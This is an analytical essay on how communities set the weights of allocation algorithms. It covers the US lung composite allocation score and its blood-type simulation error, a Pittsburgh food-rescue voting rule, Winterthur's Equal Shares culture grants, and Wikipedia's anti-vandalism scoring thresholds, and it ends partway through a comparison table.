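When someone donates lungs, a computer ranks the candidates on the waiting list. The first candidate's doctors can accept the lungs or let them go to the next candidate. Under the old rules, the program first sorted candidates into 36 categories by distance, age and blood type. The nearest zone covered hospitals within 250 nautical miles (about 460 kilometres) of the donor. Within each category, the program ranked candidates aged 12 or over by a lung allocation score. The score combined how long a person would probably live without a transplant with how long they would probably live after one, and gave the first twice the weight.

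Every candidate in a higher category came before every candidate in a lower one. *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021), a briefing for the network's board, gives the example of a candidate with a compatible blood type 251 nautical miles from the donor. However ill that candidate was, they could not rank above someone with an identical blood type 249 miles away. A two-mile difference across the zone's boundary could outweigh any difference in urgency, even though a 200-mile difference inside the zone had no effect.

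The composite allocation score replaces the categories with a total out of 100. The total is a weighted sum of scores on nine attributes, such as urgency, height and distance from the donor. An extra two miles now lowers the total by a fraction of a point, which greater urgency can easily offset. The network calls this approach continuous distribution, and its board decided in 2018 to adopt it for organs in general. Lungs went first partly because the old rules already included estimates of survival with and without a transplant.

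The public could influence the weights, but the list of objectives was largely fixed. Federal rules require the network to rank candidates by medical urgency, make the best use of organs, avoid futile transplants, promote access and place organs efficiently. The volunteer lung committee chose the attributes in 2019 and spent much of the next year on the rating scales.

### What the old rankings implied

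The network also wanted to know what weights the old categories implied. In *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*, Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021) looked for the point values that would best reproduce the order of 6,466 ranked lists, which the program had produced for adult donors' lungs in 2018. The lists had an average of 402 candidates each. Economists call this a revealed-preference analysis because it infers priorities from choices, which in this case came from a set of rules instead of a person.

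In the resulting formula, each point of the lung allocation score adds 0.040 to a candidate's total, and each nautical mile of distance subtracts 0.007. A candidate with the same blood type as the donor gets about 2.0 more than one with a different but compatible type, and a child under 12 gets 1.6 less than an older candidate. To compare the attributes, the researchers calculated how much a candidate's total changes between the best and worst values of each attribute in the data. The last column shows these amounts as shares.

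| Attribute | Range in the data | Largest effect on the total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0 to 4,415 nautical miles | 30.9 | 81% |
| Lung allocation score | about 0 to 96 | 3.8 | 10% |
| Blood type | identical or compatible | 2.0 | 5% |
| Age | 12 and over, or under 12 | 1.6 | 4% |

The 81 per cent for distance depends on the candidate 4,415 nautical miles away, whom hardly any hospital would consider for these lungs. If the furthest realistic candidate is 1,000 miles away, the same formula gives distance a weight of 48 per cent. At 500 miles it gives 32 per cent, slightly less than the 35 per cent for the lung allocation score. The old policy is the same in all three cases. This is the same scale problem as in the van service, and officials used the 81 per cent as the baseline for a national reform. Miller and Alcorn told the board that a placement weight of 10 per cent was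 a significant change from 81.

The trade-offs between factors do not depend on how far away the furthest candidate is. Twenty-five points of the lung allocation score, roughly a quarter of its scale, were worth as much as being about 143 nautical miles closer. An identical blood type was worth 288 miles. These figures are averages, because a mile mattered a great deal at the edge of a zone and not at all elsewhere. The formula reproduced the old rankings well, with an average rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean identical lists. Stewart and colleagues caution that the values it revealed were not necessarily the ones policymakers had intended.

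### The community compares six goals

In the summer of 2020 the network invited anyone interested to take part in an online analytic hierarchy process (AHP) exercise, which it promoted at regional meetings and through patient organisations. *Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Alcorn, 2020) reports that 196 people responded, of whom 44 per cent worked at transplant hospitals and 31 per cent were patients. The patient group were mostly transplant recipients and their relatives, so few respondents were still waiting for lungs.

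Participants compared six goals two at a time. The goals were to help the sickest candidates first, favour those likely to survive at least a year after a transplant, help people who are biologically hard to match, give priority to patients under 18, reward people who had donated an organ, and place organs efficiently. Participants then compared two parts of the efficiency goal with each other. Those who finished in one session took an average of eight minutes, or about half a minute for each of the 16 comparisons.

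Some comments suggest that this was too fast. One person took "medically harder to match" to mean that the patient was an exact match for the donor, which is nearly the opposite of its meaning. Another wanted distance to count for more once urgency passed a threshold, which no fixed weight can express.

Opinions varied widely within groups, but some differences between groups were clear. Staff at transplant hospitals were the only group to rank medical urgency first. People who worked for organ procurement organisations, which recover organs from donors, put prior living donors first, while every other group ranked them last or second to last. All the groups gave survival after a transplant a larger share of the weight than it had in the old lung allocation score. When Alcorn considered only the two survival goals, the general public gave 64 per cent of the weight to survival after a transplant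 and hospital staff gave it 44 per cent, compared with 33 per cent in the old score.

Because hospital staff were so numerous, Alcorn also calculated results with six groups counted equally. This reduced hospital staff's share of the influence from 44 per cent to 17, but it also reduced patients' share from 31 per cent to 17. The other four groups, with about 49 people between them, now had two thirds of the influence. Three of those four groups were professionals of some kind. Alcorn reminded the committee that the exercise was not an opinion survey and advised it to read the comments alongside the numbers.

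The comments changed one of the objectives. Several participants objected that nobody has a lung transplant in order to live one more year. After an analysis found that five-year predictions were about as reliable as one-year ones, the committee switched to expected survival over five years. But people had weighted the one-year version, and nobody repeated the exercise to find out how they would weight the new one.

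### Working back from outcomes to weights

Transplant committees usually choose weights, simulate them, and revise them if they dislike the results. Papalexopoulos and colleagues, a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the organisation that runs the network, built a dashboard that starts from the desired outcomes instead. The user sets targets for outcomes such as deaths, travel distances and transplant rates for children, and a program finds the weights that come closest to meeting them.

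In one example, the user asks for as few deaths as possible, a median distance of no more than 200 nautical miles, and a transplant rate for children under 12 at least as high as under the old policy. Within seconds the program returns weights and predicted outcomes. In this case total deaths fell from 1,077 to 932, and the median distance stayed at 200 nautical miles. A full simulation of the waiting list takes far longer, so the team combined simulation with regression and machine learning to make the search practical.

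Setting targets spares people from guessing what a weight will do, but it does not remove the value judgements. If no set of weights can meet all the targets, the program picks the set with the smallest total relative shortfall. Missing a target for deaths by 10 per cent then counts the same as missing a target for distance by 10 per cent, a trade-off few people would choose if asked directly.

The team's most influential result was a curve of waiting-list deaths against distance. For each of a series of limits on median distance, the program searched for the policy with the fewest deaths, without widening the gaps in transplant rates between groups. Some of these policies had the same median distance as the old rules and over 100 fewer deaths a year. The curve bent at a placement weight of about 10 per cent. Below that weight, lungs travelled further without saving many more lives, and above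 it deaths rose quickly.

The curve relied on patient data from 2009 to 2011, about a decade old when the committee used it. A second set of simulations used patients from 2018 and 2019. *Expected effect of the lung Composite Allocation Score system* (Valapour, Lehr and colleagues, 2022) describes six versions of the new score. The table includes the three that weight the two survival goals equally, and it shows total deaths over the two years.

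| Policy | Waiting-list deaths | Median distance |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 435 | 195 nautical miles |
| New score, placement at 20% | 280 | 236 |
| New score, placement at 15% | 269 | 283 |
| New score, placement at 10% | 260 | 353 |

On these newer figures, 155 of the 175 lives saved came from replacing the old rules with the version of the score that gave placement the most weight. Cutting the placement weight from 20 to 10 per cent saved another 20 lives and added 117 miles to the median distance. People have to decide whether saving those 20 lives justifies the extra flights, costs and hours in transit, because that judgment can't be read off a bend in a curve. Even so, abandoning fixed boundaries mattered much more than the exact weight on distance.

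### Who decided each weight

The first column counts the six groups of respondents equally and adds up to 98, presumably because of rounding. The second column contains the answers of the committee members, who had also done the exercise. The board approved the committee's proposal in December 2021, and the weights in the last column took effect in March 2023. The board voted on the policy again in November 2025.

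| Objective | Community | Committee's own answers | In force from March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting-list survival | 18% | 27% | 25% |
| Survival after a transplant | 19% | 10% | 25% |
| Biology | 18% | 19% | 15% |
| Patients under 18 | 22% | 26% | 20% |
| Prior living donors | 11% | 9% | 5% |
| Placement efficiency | 10% | 9% | 10% |

Alcorn's table gives the committee's weight for biology as 10 per cent, but its column then adds up to only 91 per cent. The same document gives the committee's split between equity and utility as 54 to 46, which is possible only if biology had 19 per cent.

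The community's influence is clearest in the balance between the two survival goals. Committee members had given waiting-list survival nearly three times as much weight as survival after a transplant, an even higher ratio than in the old score. Respondents had weighted the two almost equally, and the committee adopted that balance in the final policy.

The community and the committee each gave the two survival goals a total of 37 per cent, but the policy gives them 50. In the second round of simulations, the committee fixed the combined weight of biology, children and prior donors at 40 per cent, so every point it took from placement went to survival. Miller and Alcorn told the board that the community wanted about a quarter of the score for each survival goal, although Alcorn's table shows 18 and 19 per cent. They may have been using results in which the groups did not count equally.

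They also told the board that weighting waiting-list survival and survival after a transplant at 25 per cent each gave the best combined survival of the versions simulated. The published averages cast doubt on this. With placement at 10 per cent, giving waiting-list survival twice the weight of survival after a transplant led to 231 deaths on the list, compared with 260 under equal weights. The share of recipients who died within two years of their transplant was 23.71 per cent, compared with 23.44, or about 14 more people among 5,100 recipients. On these figures, equal weights led to more deaths than they prevented. They make more sense as a judgement about longer survival, which the objective measures and the community asked for in its comments, but the simulation followed recipients for only two years.

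Respondents in the community exercise gave children a weight of 22 per cent, and the MIT simulations indicated that raising the weight above 20 would improve children's transplant rates little. Every candidate under 18 therefore gets 20 points. An otherwise identical adult would need an urgency score 80 points higher, on a scale of 100, to have the same total.

The 10 per cent weight on placement also has two explanations. Papalexopoulos and colleagues attribute it to the bend in their curve, while Miller and Alcorn start from the community's 10 per cent and then cite the simulations. The community's preference and the simulations both supported 10 per cent, so the committee never had to choose between them. If respondents had wanted 20 per cent and the curve had still bent at 10, the committee's choice would have shown more clearly which one decided the weight.

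The committee gave prior living donors less weight than the community wanted. It argued that these donors hardly ever need lungs, and that a higher weight for them would reduce the weight on something else. But if all the other weights shrink in the same proportion, candidates who have never donated stay in the same order. Because prior donors are so rare, the higher weight would have affected very few people. The committee's better argument was that a candidate whose earlier donation had harmed their health would already get points for urgency.

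The committee used modelling to set the weight on biology, which it divided equally between blood type, height and the antibodies that make some patients reject most donors' organs. The MIT team's results suggested that a weight above 10 per cent for blood type would overcorrect and leave patients with types A and AB worse off, while the other simulations supported a weight of about 5 per cent.

The committee also drew every rating scale. The scale for waiting-list survival is a steep curve. Someone who would probably die within a day without a transplant can get all 25 points, while someone likely to live for nearly a year gets a fraction of one. Miller and Alcorn defend the curve as fair because losing a day takes away a quarter of the remaining chances for someone who can wait four days, but only a hundredth for someone who can wait 100. The argument is reasonable, but the comparisons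 in the AHP exercise did not cover it. A straight line with the same 25 per cent weight would have produced a different ranking.

When the proposal went out for comment in August and September 2021, some people asked for more weight on prior donors or on travel costs, or less on survival after a transplant because it is harder to predict. The committee kept its weights but changed some of the rules for exceptions, under which doctors can ask a review board to raise a candidate's score.

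### Results since March 2023

The early results were mostly good. The first row of the table compares the six months before and after the change, using data from OPTN (2023). The next two rows use the one-year figures in OPTN's *Lung Transplant Rate Increases by 16 Percent*, and the last uses the three-month figures in OPTN's *Early Lung Monitoring Report Shows Increase in Transplants*. A hundred patient-years equals 100 people waiting for a year.

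| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Transplants of lungs alone | 1,387 | 1,543 |
| Transplants per 100 patient-years | 281 | 327 |
| Removals from the list for death or being too sick, per 100 patient-years | 24 | 17 |
| Median distance, in nautical miles | 193 | 344 |

The score probably did not cause all of this improvement. A ranking decides who gets a pair of lungs, and it can add transplants only if fewer lungs go unused. In Valapour and colleagues' simulations, the number of transplants rose by less than 1 per cent, so most of the actual 11 per cent increase probably came from a larger supply of usable lungs. More lungs would have reduced waiting-list deaths under the old rules too. A Columbia University study reported in HealthDay's *Use of composite allocation score for lung transplant wait list improves outcomes* (2025) also found substantially better results on the waiting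 list, but it compared successive periods, so it has the same difficulty separating the score's effect from that of a larger supply.

The simulations had predicted a median distance of 353 nautical miles with a placement weight of 10 per cent, which matched the actual figure after six months, according to OPTN's *Lung Transplants Continue to Increase Six Months Post-Implementation of New Lung Policy*. The median has since risen further. In the official data report for 2024, SRTR, the national registry of transplant recipients, found that more than half of lung transplants involved a journey of at least 500 miles, compared with less than 15 per cent before the change.

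Some groups gained less than others. The death rate among children on the waiting list stayed about the same in the first 18 months, according to OPTN's *18-month monitoring report available for lung continuous distribution policy*. Fewer than ten prior living donors joined the list in that time, and all got transplants. After statistical adjustment, women's transplant rate rose from about 0.68 of men's to 0.84, according to HealthDay's *Women continue to be less likely to receive lung transplants than men*. The points for height may have helped, since women are shorter on average. SRTR still finds differences in access by race and ethnicity, sex, blood type and height.

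It is too early to judge the weight on survival after a transplant. Six-month survival was the same before and after the change, but the objective covers five years, and the first people to receive lungs under the new score will not reach that point until 2028.

Doctors also asked for exceptions more often, and the number of registrations with at least one request rose from 38 to 120 in the first three months. Some increase was likely when every score changed at once. But exceptions the review board grants no longer expire, so a large number of them would gradually shift decisions from the published weights to the board's judgement.

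### The blood-type error

The new policy harmed one large group it was supposed to help. People with type O blood can accept lungs only from type O donors, whose lungs can also go to people with other blood types. The old categories protected type O candidates by placing anyone with the donor's own blood type ahead of others in the same zone. The new score replaced that rule with points for blood type.

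In the simulations, the change raised type O patients' share of transplants from 45.6 per cent to about 51. In reality, their transplants fell from 646 to 601 in the first six months while the total for all patients rose, so their share dropped from roughly 47 per cent to 39. A Chicago Tribune story republished by Medical Xpress (2024) puts the shortfall in the first three months at about 35 transplants.

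The network found the cause in July 2023. The simulation had not screened out incompatible blood types, so it could assign a type O patient lungs that their body would have rejected. The live system made this check, as OPTN's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase* explains, so nobody received the wrong lungs. But the committee had chosen the points for blood type using simulation results that overstated how well type O patients would fare.

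Testing the simulation against past results would probably not have revealed the mistake. Under the old rules, the simulated share of type O patients was close to the real one, most likely because the old categories already sent most type O lungs to type O patients. The mistake became serious only when the rules changed. The team could have caught it by checking whether any simulated patient had received lungs of the wrong blood type.

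The scale problem also contributed, because one of the committee's reasons for giving blood type 5 per cent was that the old policy had apparently done the same. That figure came from the analysis that compared 0 with 4,415 nautical miles. With a maximum of 1,000 miles, the same formula gives blood type 14 per cent. The old and new weights also measure different things, since the old rules rewarded a match with the particular donor and the new score rewards having a blood type that is hard to match in general.

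The network published a proposed fix in August, the board approved it on 22 September, and it took effect five days later. The fix changed the rating scale that turns each blood type into points, without asking the community for new weights. In the next three months, type O patients received 11.6 per cent more transplants than in the three months before. Death rates on the waiting list stayed similar or fell for every blood type, but the median distance rose from 379 to 417 nautical miles.

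A correction less than seven months after launch is fast for a national policy, and the network's routine monitoring had worked. But the people who lost their place in the meantime were given little explanation. Pratt's *Error in new lung transplant algorithm harmed sick and dying patients* reports that a surgeons' group asked the network to publish how many patients the error had affected. The network replied that it had disclosed the problem appropriately and that it keeps investigations into causes confidential so that those involved will speak openly. Confidentiality may have that effect, but it also prevents patients from finding out how a fault in the simulation got past the committee and the board.

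### Kidneys and other organs

The network intended lungs to be the first of several organs to use a composite score, which worried some people from the start. During the 2020 consultation, the kidney committee supported the approach and wanted to see how the community ranked the goals. But someone at another meeting called using lungs as the model for other organs "extremely disturbing", arguing that a few lung doctors could not know what other patients need.

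*Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy* reports that the MIT team has since extended its work with the network to kidneys, pancreases, hearts and livers. The kidney design has its own attributes and scales because the lung weights would not suit kidneys. A kidney lasts longer outside the body and often travels on a commercial flight, while lungs usually go by private plane once the distance exceeds about 90 nautical miles. The lung scale for placement, which drops steeply between 45 and 90 miles, would penalise kidney patients for a cost that begins at a different distance.

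## Three systems whose users set the rule: food donations, culture grants and Wikipedia

In the lung exercise, 196 people stated their priorities and a committee then chose the weights. Three other communities have tried to connect people's answers more directly to a program's rule. In Pittsburgh, people involved with a food charity built models of their own priorities, and a program combined the models' rankings. In Winterthur, residents set weights that became shares of a budget. On Wikipedia, volunteers influence how readily software reverses a suspicious edit. Winterthur and Wikipedia have used their rules for real decisions, but the published results for the food charity's rule come from a simulation.

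### Choosing who gets a food donation

A shop or canteen with food about to expire can call 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh. A staff dispatcher picks a recipient organisation, such as a shelter or food pantry, and a volunteer drives the food there. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, report that a dispatcher might have to place more than 100 donations on a busy day, and that 20 per cent of the recipient organisations got 70 per cent of the donations. Nobody had planned this, but dispatchers often chose for convenience and tended to remember organisations they had used recently.

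The charity wanted a program to help with these choices, but its staff were unsure how to balance need against distance. Many donors are in wealthier areas, so sending food to the nearest organisation saves volunteers time but can leave poorer neighbourhoods with less. The researchers spent a year building a rule with 23 participants. Three were staff, eight worked for recipient organisations, six were volunteers (counting a couple who volunteered together as one) and six worked for donors. The staff included everyone who oversaw the matching, and the others had answered an email from the charity. Almost all the participants were white.

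The people who eat the food did not take part. The charity had no contact details for them, and the researchers thought these people knew too little about how deliveries worked to judge the effects on everyone involved. Staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them.

The researchers chose eight factors that people had often mentioned in earlier interviews and for which they had reliable data.

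| Factor | How the researchers measured it |
|---|---|
| Travel time | Minutes between donor and recipient |
| Size | Clients the organisation serves each month |
| Food access | Access to fresh food in the neighbourhood, on three levels |
| Income | Median household income in the neighbourhood |
| Poverty | Share of the neighbourhood below the federal poverty line |
| Last donation | Weeks since the organisation last received food |
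| Total donations | Donations received in the last three months |
| Type of donation | Common, such as bread, or uncommon, such as meat |

Three of these factors describe how poor or badly supplied a neighbourhood is, and only one describes the length of the drive. If people tend to spread weight across all the items on a list, as the experiments on splitting suggest, this list would lead them to give need more total weight than distance.

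### Building a model of each participant

Each participant first compared 40 to 50 random pairs of organisations, choosing which one in each pair should receive a donation. The researchers used these choices to estimate the person's weights with a statistical model similar to Bradley-Terry. In a second session, participants wrote their own rule by giving points to each factor, and many then compared another 50 to 100 pairs. Finally, they saw graphs of the estimated model and their written rule, without being told which was which, and picked the one that better represented their views.

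Of the 15 people who compared the model estimated from their choices with the rule they had written, ten picked the model and five picked the rule. One of the five worked at a shelter and food pantry. The estimated model predicted 90 per cent of his answers to new pairs and his own rule only 76 per cent, but he thought a policy should follow from principles and not from a series of individual cases. A member of the charity's staff picked the estimated model because she found it more realistic. Her written rule favoured poor neighbourhoods, but she gave more weight to travel time when choosing between pairs, because they reminded her of daily operations. Eight other people left before making the comparison, but their estimated models still counted in the final rule.

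### How the models voted

For each donation, every model ranks all the organisations that could take it, and a Borda count combines the rankings. If there are m organisations, each ranking gives m − 1 points to the organisation in first place, m − 2 to the second, and so on down to zero for the last. The organisation with the most points comes first.

The participants also decided how much each group should count. All but one thought a group's influence should depend on its role. On average they gave the charity's staff 46 per cent of the votes, recipient organisations 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11. Most gave staff the largest share because staff knew the whole operation. Even donors gave their own group a small share, because their part ends when the food leaves the building. The researchers divided each group's votes equally among its members, so each staff member's model had about 15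 votes out of 100, each recipient organisation's had three, and each donor's had fewer than two.

As a simple example of how the Borda count combines these votes, suppose three food pantries could take a donation and the members of each group agree with one another.

| Group | Votes | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | A | B | C |
| Recipient organisations | 24 | C | B | A |
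| Volunteers | 19 | B | A | C |
| Donors | 11 | B | C | A |

With two points for a first choice and one for a second, B gets 130 points, A gets 111 and C gets 59. If only first choices counted, A would win with the staff's 46 votes. B wins the Borda count because no group ranks it last.

The researchers used this rule because a model sometimes mispredicts what its owner would choose, and they wanted a voting rule that was robust to such errors. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) prove in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* that the Borda count is robust in this way, while rules that always follow the majority between each pair of options are not.

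Lee and colleagues also argue that participants could hardly gain by misreporting their priorities, because each model affects many unpredictable decisions. This argument is less convincing for recipient organisations, since a pantry in a very poor neighbourhood benefits from a high weight on poverty in almost every decision about where to send food. The better protection against misreporting was that a single pantry's model had only 3 per cent of the votes.

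### What the rule did in simulation

The researchers ran the rule on 1,760 donations that the charity received between March and August 2018, with 380 organisations as possible recipients. The simulation skipped any organisation that was closed or did not accept that type of food.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Combined models |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality of donations, from 0 (equal) to 100 | 68 | 42 |
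| Donations to the median organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to any organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The combined models spread the food more evenly than the dispatchers had, sent more of it to poor areas and shortened the typical drive. The dispatchers' choices were therefore well short of the efficient frontier, and at least part of the conflict between need and distance came from how they had been choosing.

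It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from participation, because the researchers compared their rule only with dispatchers and chance, not with weights chosen by the staff alone. Picking an eligible organisation at random spread donations more evenly than the combined models did, with an inequality score of 32, but it ignored need and distance. Past records also could not show whether volunteers would have accepted the new trips.

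Participation changed what people knew about each other. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but the volunteers' models varied widely, and some gave need as much weight as travel time. The staff also learned that they disagreed about whether to favour medium-sized or large organisations. Eight participants felt more sympathy for the charity afterwards, partly because they had found the choices difficult themselves. One volunteer trusted it less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to poverty and food access, though she still considered the combined rule fair. Another participant, who worked for a donor, said he trusted the algorithm because he had come to know the researchers. Most people affected by a city's algorithm could not come to trust it this way, because they will never meet its designers.

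### Whether the rule ever ran the service

Lee and colleagues designed the rule to advise dispatchers, who made the final choice. Their software showed the top twelve organisations for a donation, with each group's average ranking. They built the software into the charity's database, but participants tried it on a researcher's laptop. The researchers said their next step was a field trial.

There is no published evidence that this trial took place, so the rule is not known to have been used live. Procaccia (2026), one of its designers, still presented only the results on historical data in *Social Choice and AI*, a lecture at Harvard. The charity has adopted other research tools. *RescueLens* (2025) describes one that has sorted volunteers' feedback since May 2025, and *A Deployment Study of a Data-Driven Volunteer Engagement System for Food Security* describes another that deals with uncertainty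 about volunteers. *People Over Algorithms*, published by Food Rescue Hero, the software platform that grew out of the charity, argues for keeping people with local knowledge at the centre of decisions.

Food Drop, a similar service in Indiana, finds food banks for truckloads of food that a buyer has rejected. Mertzanidis, Psomas and Verma launched its platform in April 2024 without asking anyone for weights, and they describe its rule in *Automating Food Drop* (2024). The program finds the food bank nearest to the driver's starting point and the one nearest to the destination, then offers the load to whichever has received less food per person it serves. If five food banks in a row decline, a person takes over.

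In simulations for Indiana, drivers travelled 12 per cent further on average than they would have on the best route through a food bank. The rule can never make a driver travel more than three times that distance, and Mertzanidis and colleagues prove that no rule with a lower limit can guarantee any meaningful degree of fairness. The Indiana rule is much easier to run and explain than the Pittsburgh rule, but the researchers decided what fairness meant, and food banks can only accept or decline a load.

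### Winterthur turns weights into money

The Kultur Komitee gives away about 400,000 Swiss francs a year to cultural projects in Winterthur. The money comes from a foundation, the Stiftung für Kunst, Kultur und Geschichte, which set up the committee in 2021 to bring in people from outside the established arts scene. *Komitee Equal Shares* (Yang and Scheurer, 2025) describes the 2025 round. The foundation invited 250 residents chosen by lot. Of these, 42 accepted, and the 38 who stayed each received 500 francs. They were older and better educated than the city's population as a whole, as volunteers in Switzerland tend to be. Scheurer works for the foundation and Yang helped design the process, so both have an interest in its success.

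The previous year's committee had spent half the money through an online vote and the other half through group discussion. The most popular projects won the vote, so the group never discussed them. Some members were also unsure whether to support what they liked or what they thought the city needed. Under the 2025 design, members did both, in separate steps, for every project.

In November 2024 the members met for a day and a half and agreed on eight "fields of impact", the effects they wanted the money to have. Each member then divided 15 points among the fields online. Each also chose what share of the budget should follow the fields, with the rest following individual votes. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent for the fields. The mean was 49.5 and the median 50, so the choice between them made no difference, and the organisers split the budget of 380,000 francs in half.

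| Field of impact | Weight | Approximate budget in francs |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity and learning | 19% | 36,000 |
| Community and connection | 18% | 34,000 |
| Public space and accessibility | 15% | 28,000 |
| Emotional impact | 13% | 24,000 |
| Support for newcomers | 11% | 21,000 |
| Audience creativity | 10% | 19,000 |
| Nature and environment | 9% | 17,000 |
| Tradition and history | 6% | 11,000 |

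The published weights add up to 101 per cent because of rounding, so the budgets here are scaled to total 190,000 francs. If the 36 members who came to the decision day shared the other 190,000 equally, each had about 5,300 francs. The budget for tradition, the smallest field, was therefore about the same as two members' shares.

### The Method of Equal Shares

These budgets hold virtual money, which a program uses to decide which projects win. The foundation then pays the grants. The procedure builds on the Method of Equal Shares, which funds a project only if its supporters can together cover its cost from their equal budgets.

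Suppose ten residents have 10,000 francs to give away, 1,000 each. Seven of them support both a concert and a play, and six of those seven also support a workshop. The remaining three residents support a garden.

| Project | Cost | Supporters | Cost per supporter | Most votes first | Equal Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concert | 5,600 | 7 | 800 | Funded | Not funded |
| Play | 4,200 | 7 | 600 | Funded | Funded |
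| Workshop | 2,400 | 6 | 400 | Not funded | Funded |
| Garden | 2,700 | 3 | 900 | Not funded | Funded |

Many cities fund the projects with the most votes until the money runs out. In this example, that rule would fund the concert and the play, and the three garden supporters would get nothing. Equal Shares starts with the project that costs each supporter least. This is the workshop, for which six supporters pay 400 francs each. The play's seven supporters then pay 600 each, which leaves them with only 400 francs between them, too little for the concert. The other three people still have their 1,000 francs each and can pay for the garden.

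When supporters like a project to different degrees, the method charges them in proportion. It looks for the lowest price q, in francs per unit of support, at which

cost = the sum over all voters of min(q × support, money left)

A voter who gave a project three points pays three times as much as a voter who gave it one point, unless their money runs out first. The program funds the project with the lowest q, deducts the payments and repeats the calculation until the voters can't afford another project.

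In Winterthur, each field of impact also counted as a voter, with a budget that depended on its weight. The version Yang and Scheurer describe also picks projects in a different order. For each project, it multiplies each voter's remaining money by their level of support and adds up the results. It then funds the project with the highest total among those whose total covers the cost. Yang and Scheurer acknowledge that it is debatable whether the method still counts as proportional when budgets are so unequal.

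### The decision day

Before the decision day in March 2025, members each rated about 30 of the 121 proposals at home. On the morning of the decision day, they discussed projects in groups, one for each field, and the groups awarded points. Fields with more weight had larger groups and more points to give. Each member sat in two groups. In the afternoon, members walked around an exhibition of the proposals and each distributed 20 points of their own. The program calculated the result within minutes and produced "voting receipts" that showed how much each member and each field had contributed to each project.

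The committee gave 378,901 francs to 43 projects. Yang and Scheurer compared this with two hypothetical results in which projects won in order of points until the money ran out.

| Rule | Projects | Average grant in francs |
|---|---|---|
| Individual points only, highest first | 35 | 10,855 |
| Group points only, highest first | 33 | 11,476 |
| Equal Shares with both | 43 | 8,812 |

A travelling puppet theatre that asked for 14,893 francs received 37 points from 17 members and 26 points from the groups, and neither total would have been enough alone.

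Yang and Scheurer also scored each result by how well its projects matched the eight fields, using the members' own descriptions of the proposals. The actual result scored 86, and the other two scored 71 and 68.5. But the score rises with the number of projects. The score per project is about two in all three cases, so the average project matched the fields about equally well under each rule. The comparison shows that Equal Shares funded more, smaller projects, but not what the committee would have funded if it had weighted its fields differently.

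The groups probably had more influence than the even split suggests, because members saw the groups' points before they cast their own. Members were much more likely to give points to a project with broad support from other groups, and that support predicted their votes better than the ratings they had given at home. One member felt that individual voices had been somewhat lost. To some extent members also did the opposite, holding back points from projects that already seemed certain to win.

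Of the 32 members who answered a survey, 30 were satisfied or fairly satisfied with their opportunities to take part in the selection. But the organisers presented the results in a hurry at the end of the day, and some members said they could not follow how the program had reached them. One said that others had not realised that small projects needed fewer points than large ones. Several trusted the method anyway, and one was relieved not to have to get everything right alone. Trusting a carefully designed process is reasonable, but members who did so would not have noticed a mistake in the program.

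### Wikipedia and the cost of a wrong reversal

Almost anyone can edit a Wikipedia article. Volunteers check new edits and revert the damaging ones. There are too many edits to check by hand, so software scores each one by how likely it is to be harmful. As with Smart Check in Amsterdam, somebody has to set the score at which the software acts. With a lower threshold, the software catches more vandalism but also reverts more good edits.

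Vandalism misleads readers until somebody removes it, while wrongly reverting an edit can drive away a new contributor. *Keeping Community in the Loop* (Smith, Yu and colleagues, 2020) cites research showing that many newcomers left after automated tools reverted their first edits, despite a community policy of treating beginners kindly.

English Wikipedia has used a bot called ClueBot NG to revert vandalism since 2010. Its volunteer operators decide what share of good edits they will let it revert by mistake, then set the threshold for reverting to match. By their figures, the bot catches about 55 per cent of vandalism if it may wrongly revert 0.25 per cent of good edits, and about 40 per cent if the limit is 0.1 per cent. They moved from the higher limit to the lower one.

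This choice implies a weight for wrong reversals relative to missed vandalism. If 5,000 of every 100,000 edits are vandalism, the stricter limit lets through 750 more acts of vandalism and saves about 140 good edits. The operators therefore chose as if one wrong reversal were at least as bad as about five missed acts of vandalism. The bot also follows a constraint that normally stops it from reverting the same person on the same page more than once a day, so a contributor who restores a good edit can usually keep it in place.

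### From ORES to the current tools

In 2015 the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia's servers, launched a shared scoring service called ORES. By 2020 it covered 42 language editions. Earlier tools each had their own model, so a volunteer who wanted to build a new tool had to start from scratch. ORES gave everyone the same scores and let the builders of each tool decide how to use them. In many languages, volunteers labelled a sample of past edits as damaging or harmless, and the model learned from their judgements.

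This arrangement allowed several thresholds at once. A bot that reverts edits by itself needs a very high threshold, while a volunteer who checks each edit can use a lower one because a false alarm takes only a few seconds to read. Wikipedia's recent changes page lets volunteers choose between a broad filter that catches most problems and a narrow one that is usually right.

Smith and colleagues interviewed 16 people who built, used or studied ORES and found five shared values: ORES should reduce work, leave the final say to people, suit different ways of working, encourage new and varied contributors, and earn the community's trust. The interviewees' roles made no obvious difference to these values, but the values can conflict. For example, a bot that acts alone saves the most work but gives people the least say. Sixteen interviews could easily miss disagreements, and the researchers found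 newcomers especially hard to recruit. People who had left after their edits were wrongly reversed would be even harder to find. The creator of ORES was one of the interviewees and also co-wrote the study, though he did not help analyse the interviews.

The Foundation has since replaced ORES with Lift Wing, whose main models for this task predict whether other editors will revert an edit. These models can learn from past reverts without volunteers labelling anything, which makes it practical to cover small language editions. But this also changes the objective. If experienced editors have been too quick to revert newcomers, a model that predicts their behaviour will treat newcomers' good edits as risky.

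Since 2024 the Foundation has also offered Automoderator, which automatically reverts edits in language editions whose communities choose to use it. Turkish Wikipedia was one of the first. Each edition's administrators select a caution level from a list and can exempt trusted groups of users. The Foundation builds the model and defines the levels. A local community can therefore set the threshold without writing code or running a bot, but it has less control over what the score measures.

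### What does not carry over to a city or a platform

The three systems differ in how much their users decided and in who can change the rule later.

| | Food charity | Culture fund | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who shaped the rule | 23 participants from four groups | 38 residents drawn by lot | Tool builders and volunteers who join discussions |
| What users set | Weights on eight factors, and each group's votes | The fields, their weights and the split with individual votes | How cautious the tools are, and whether to use them |
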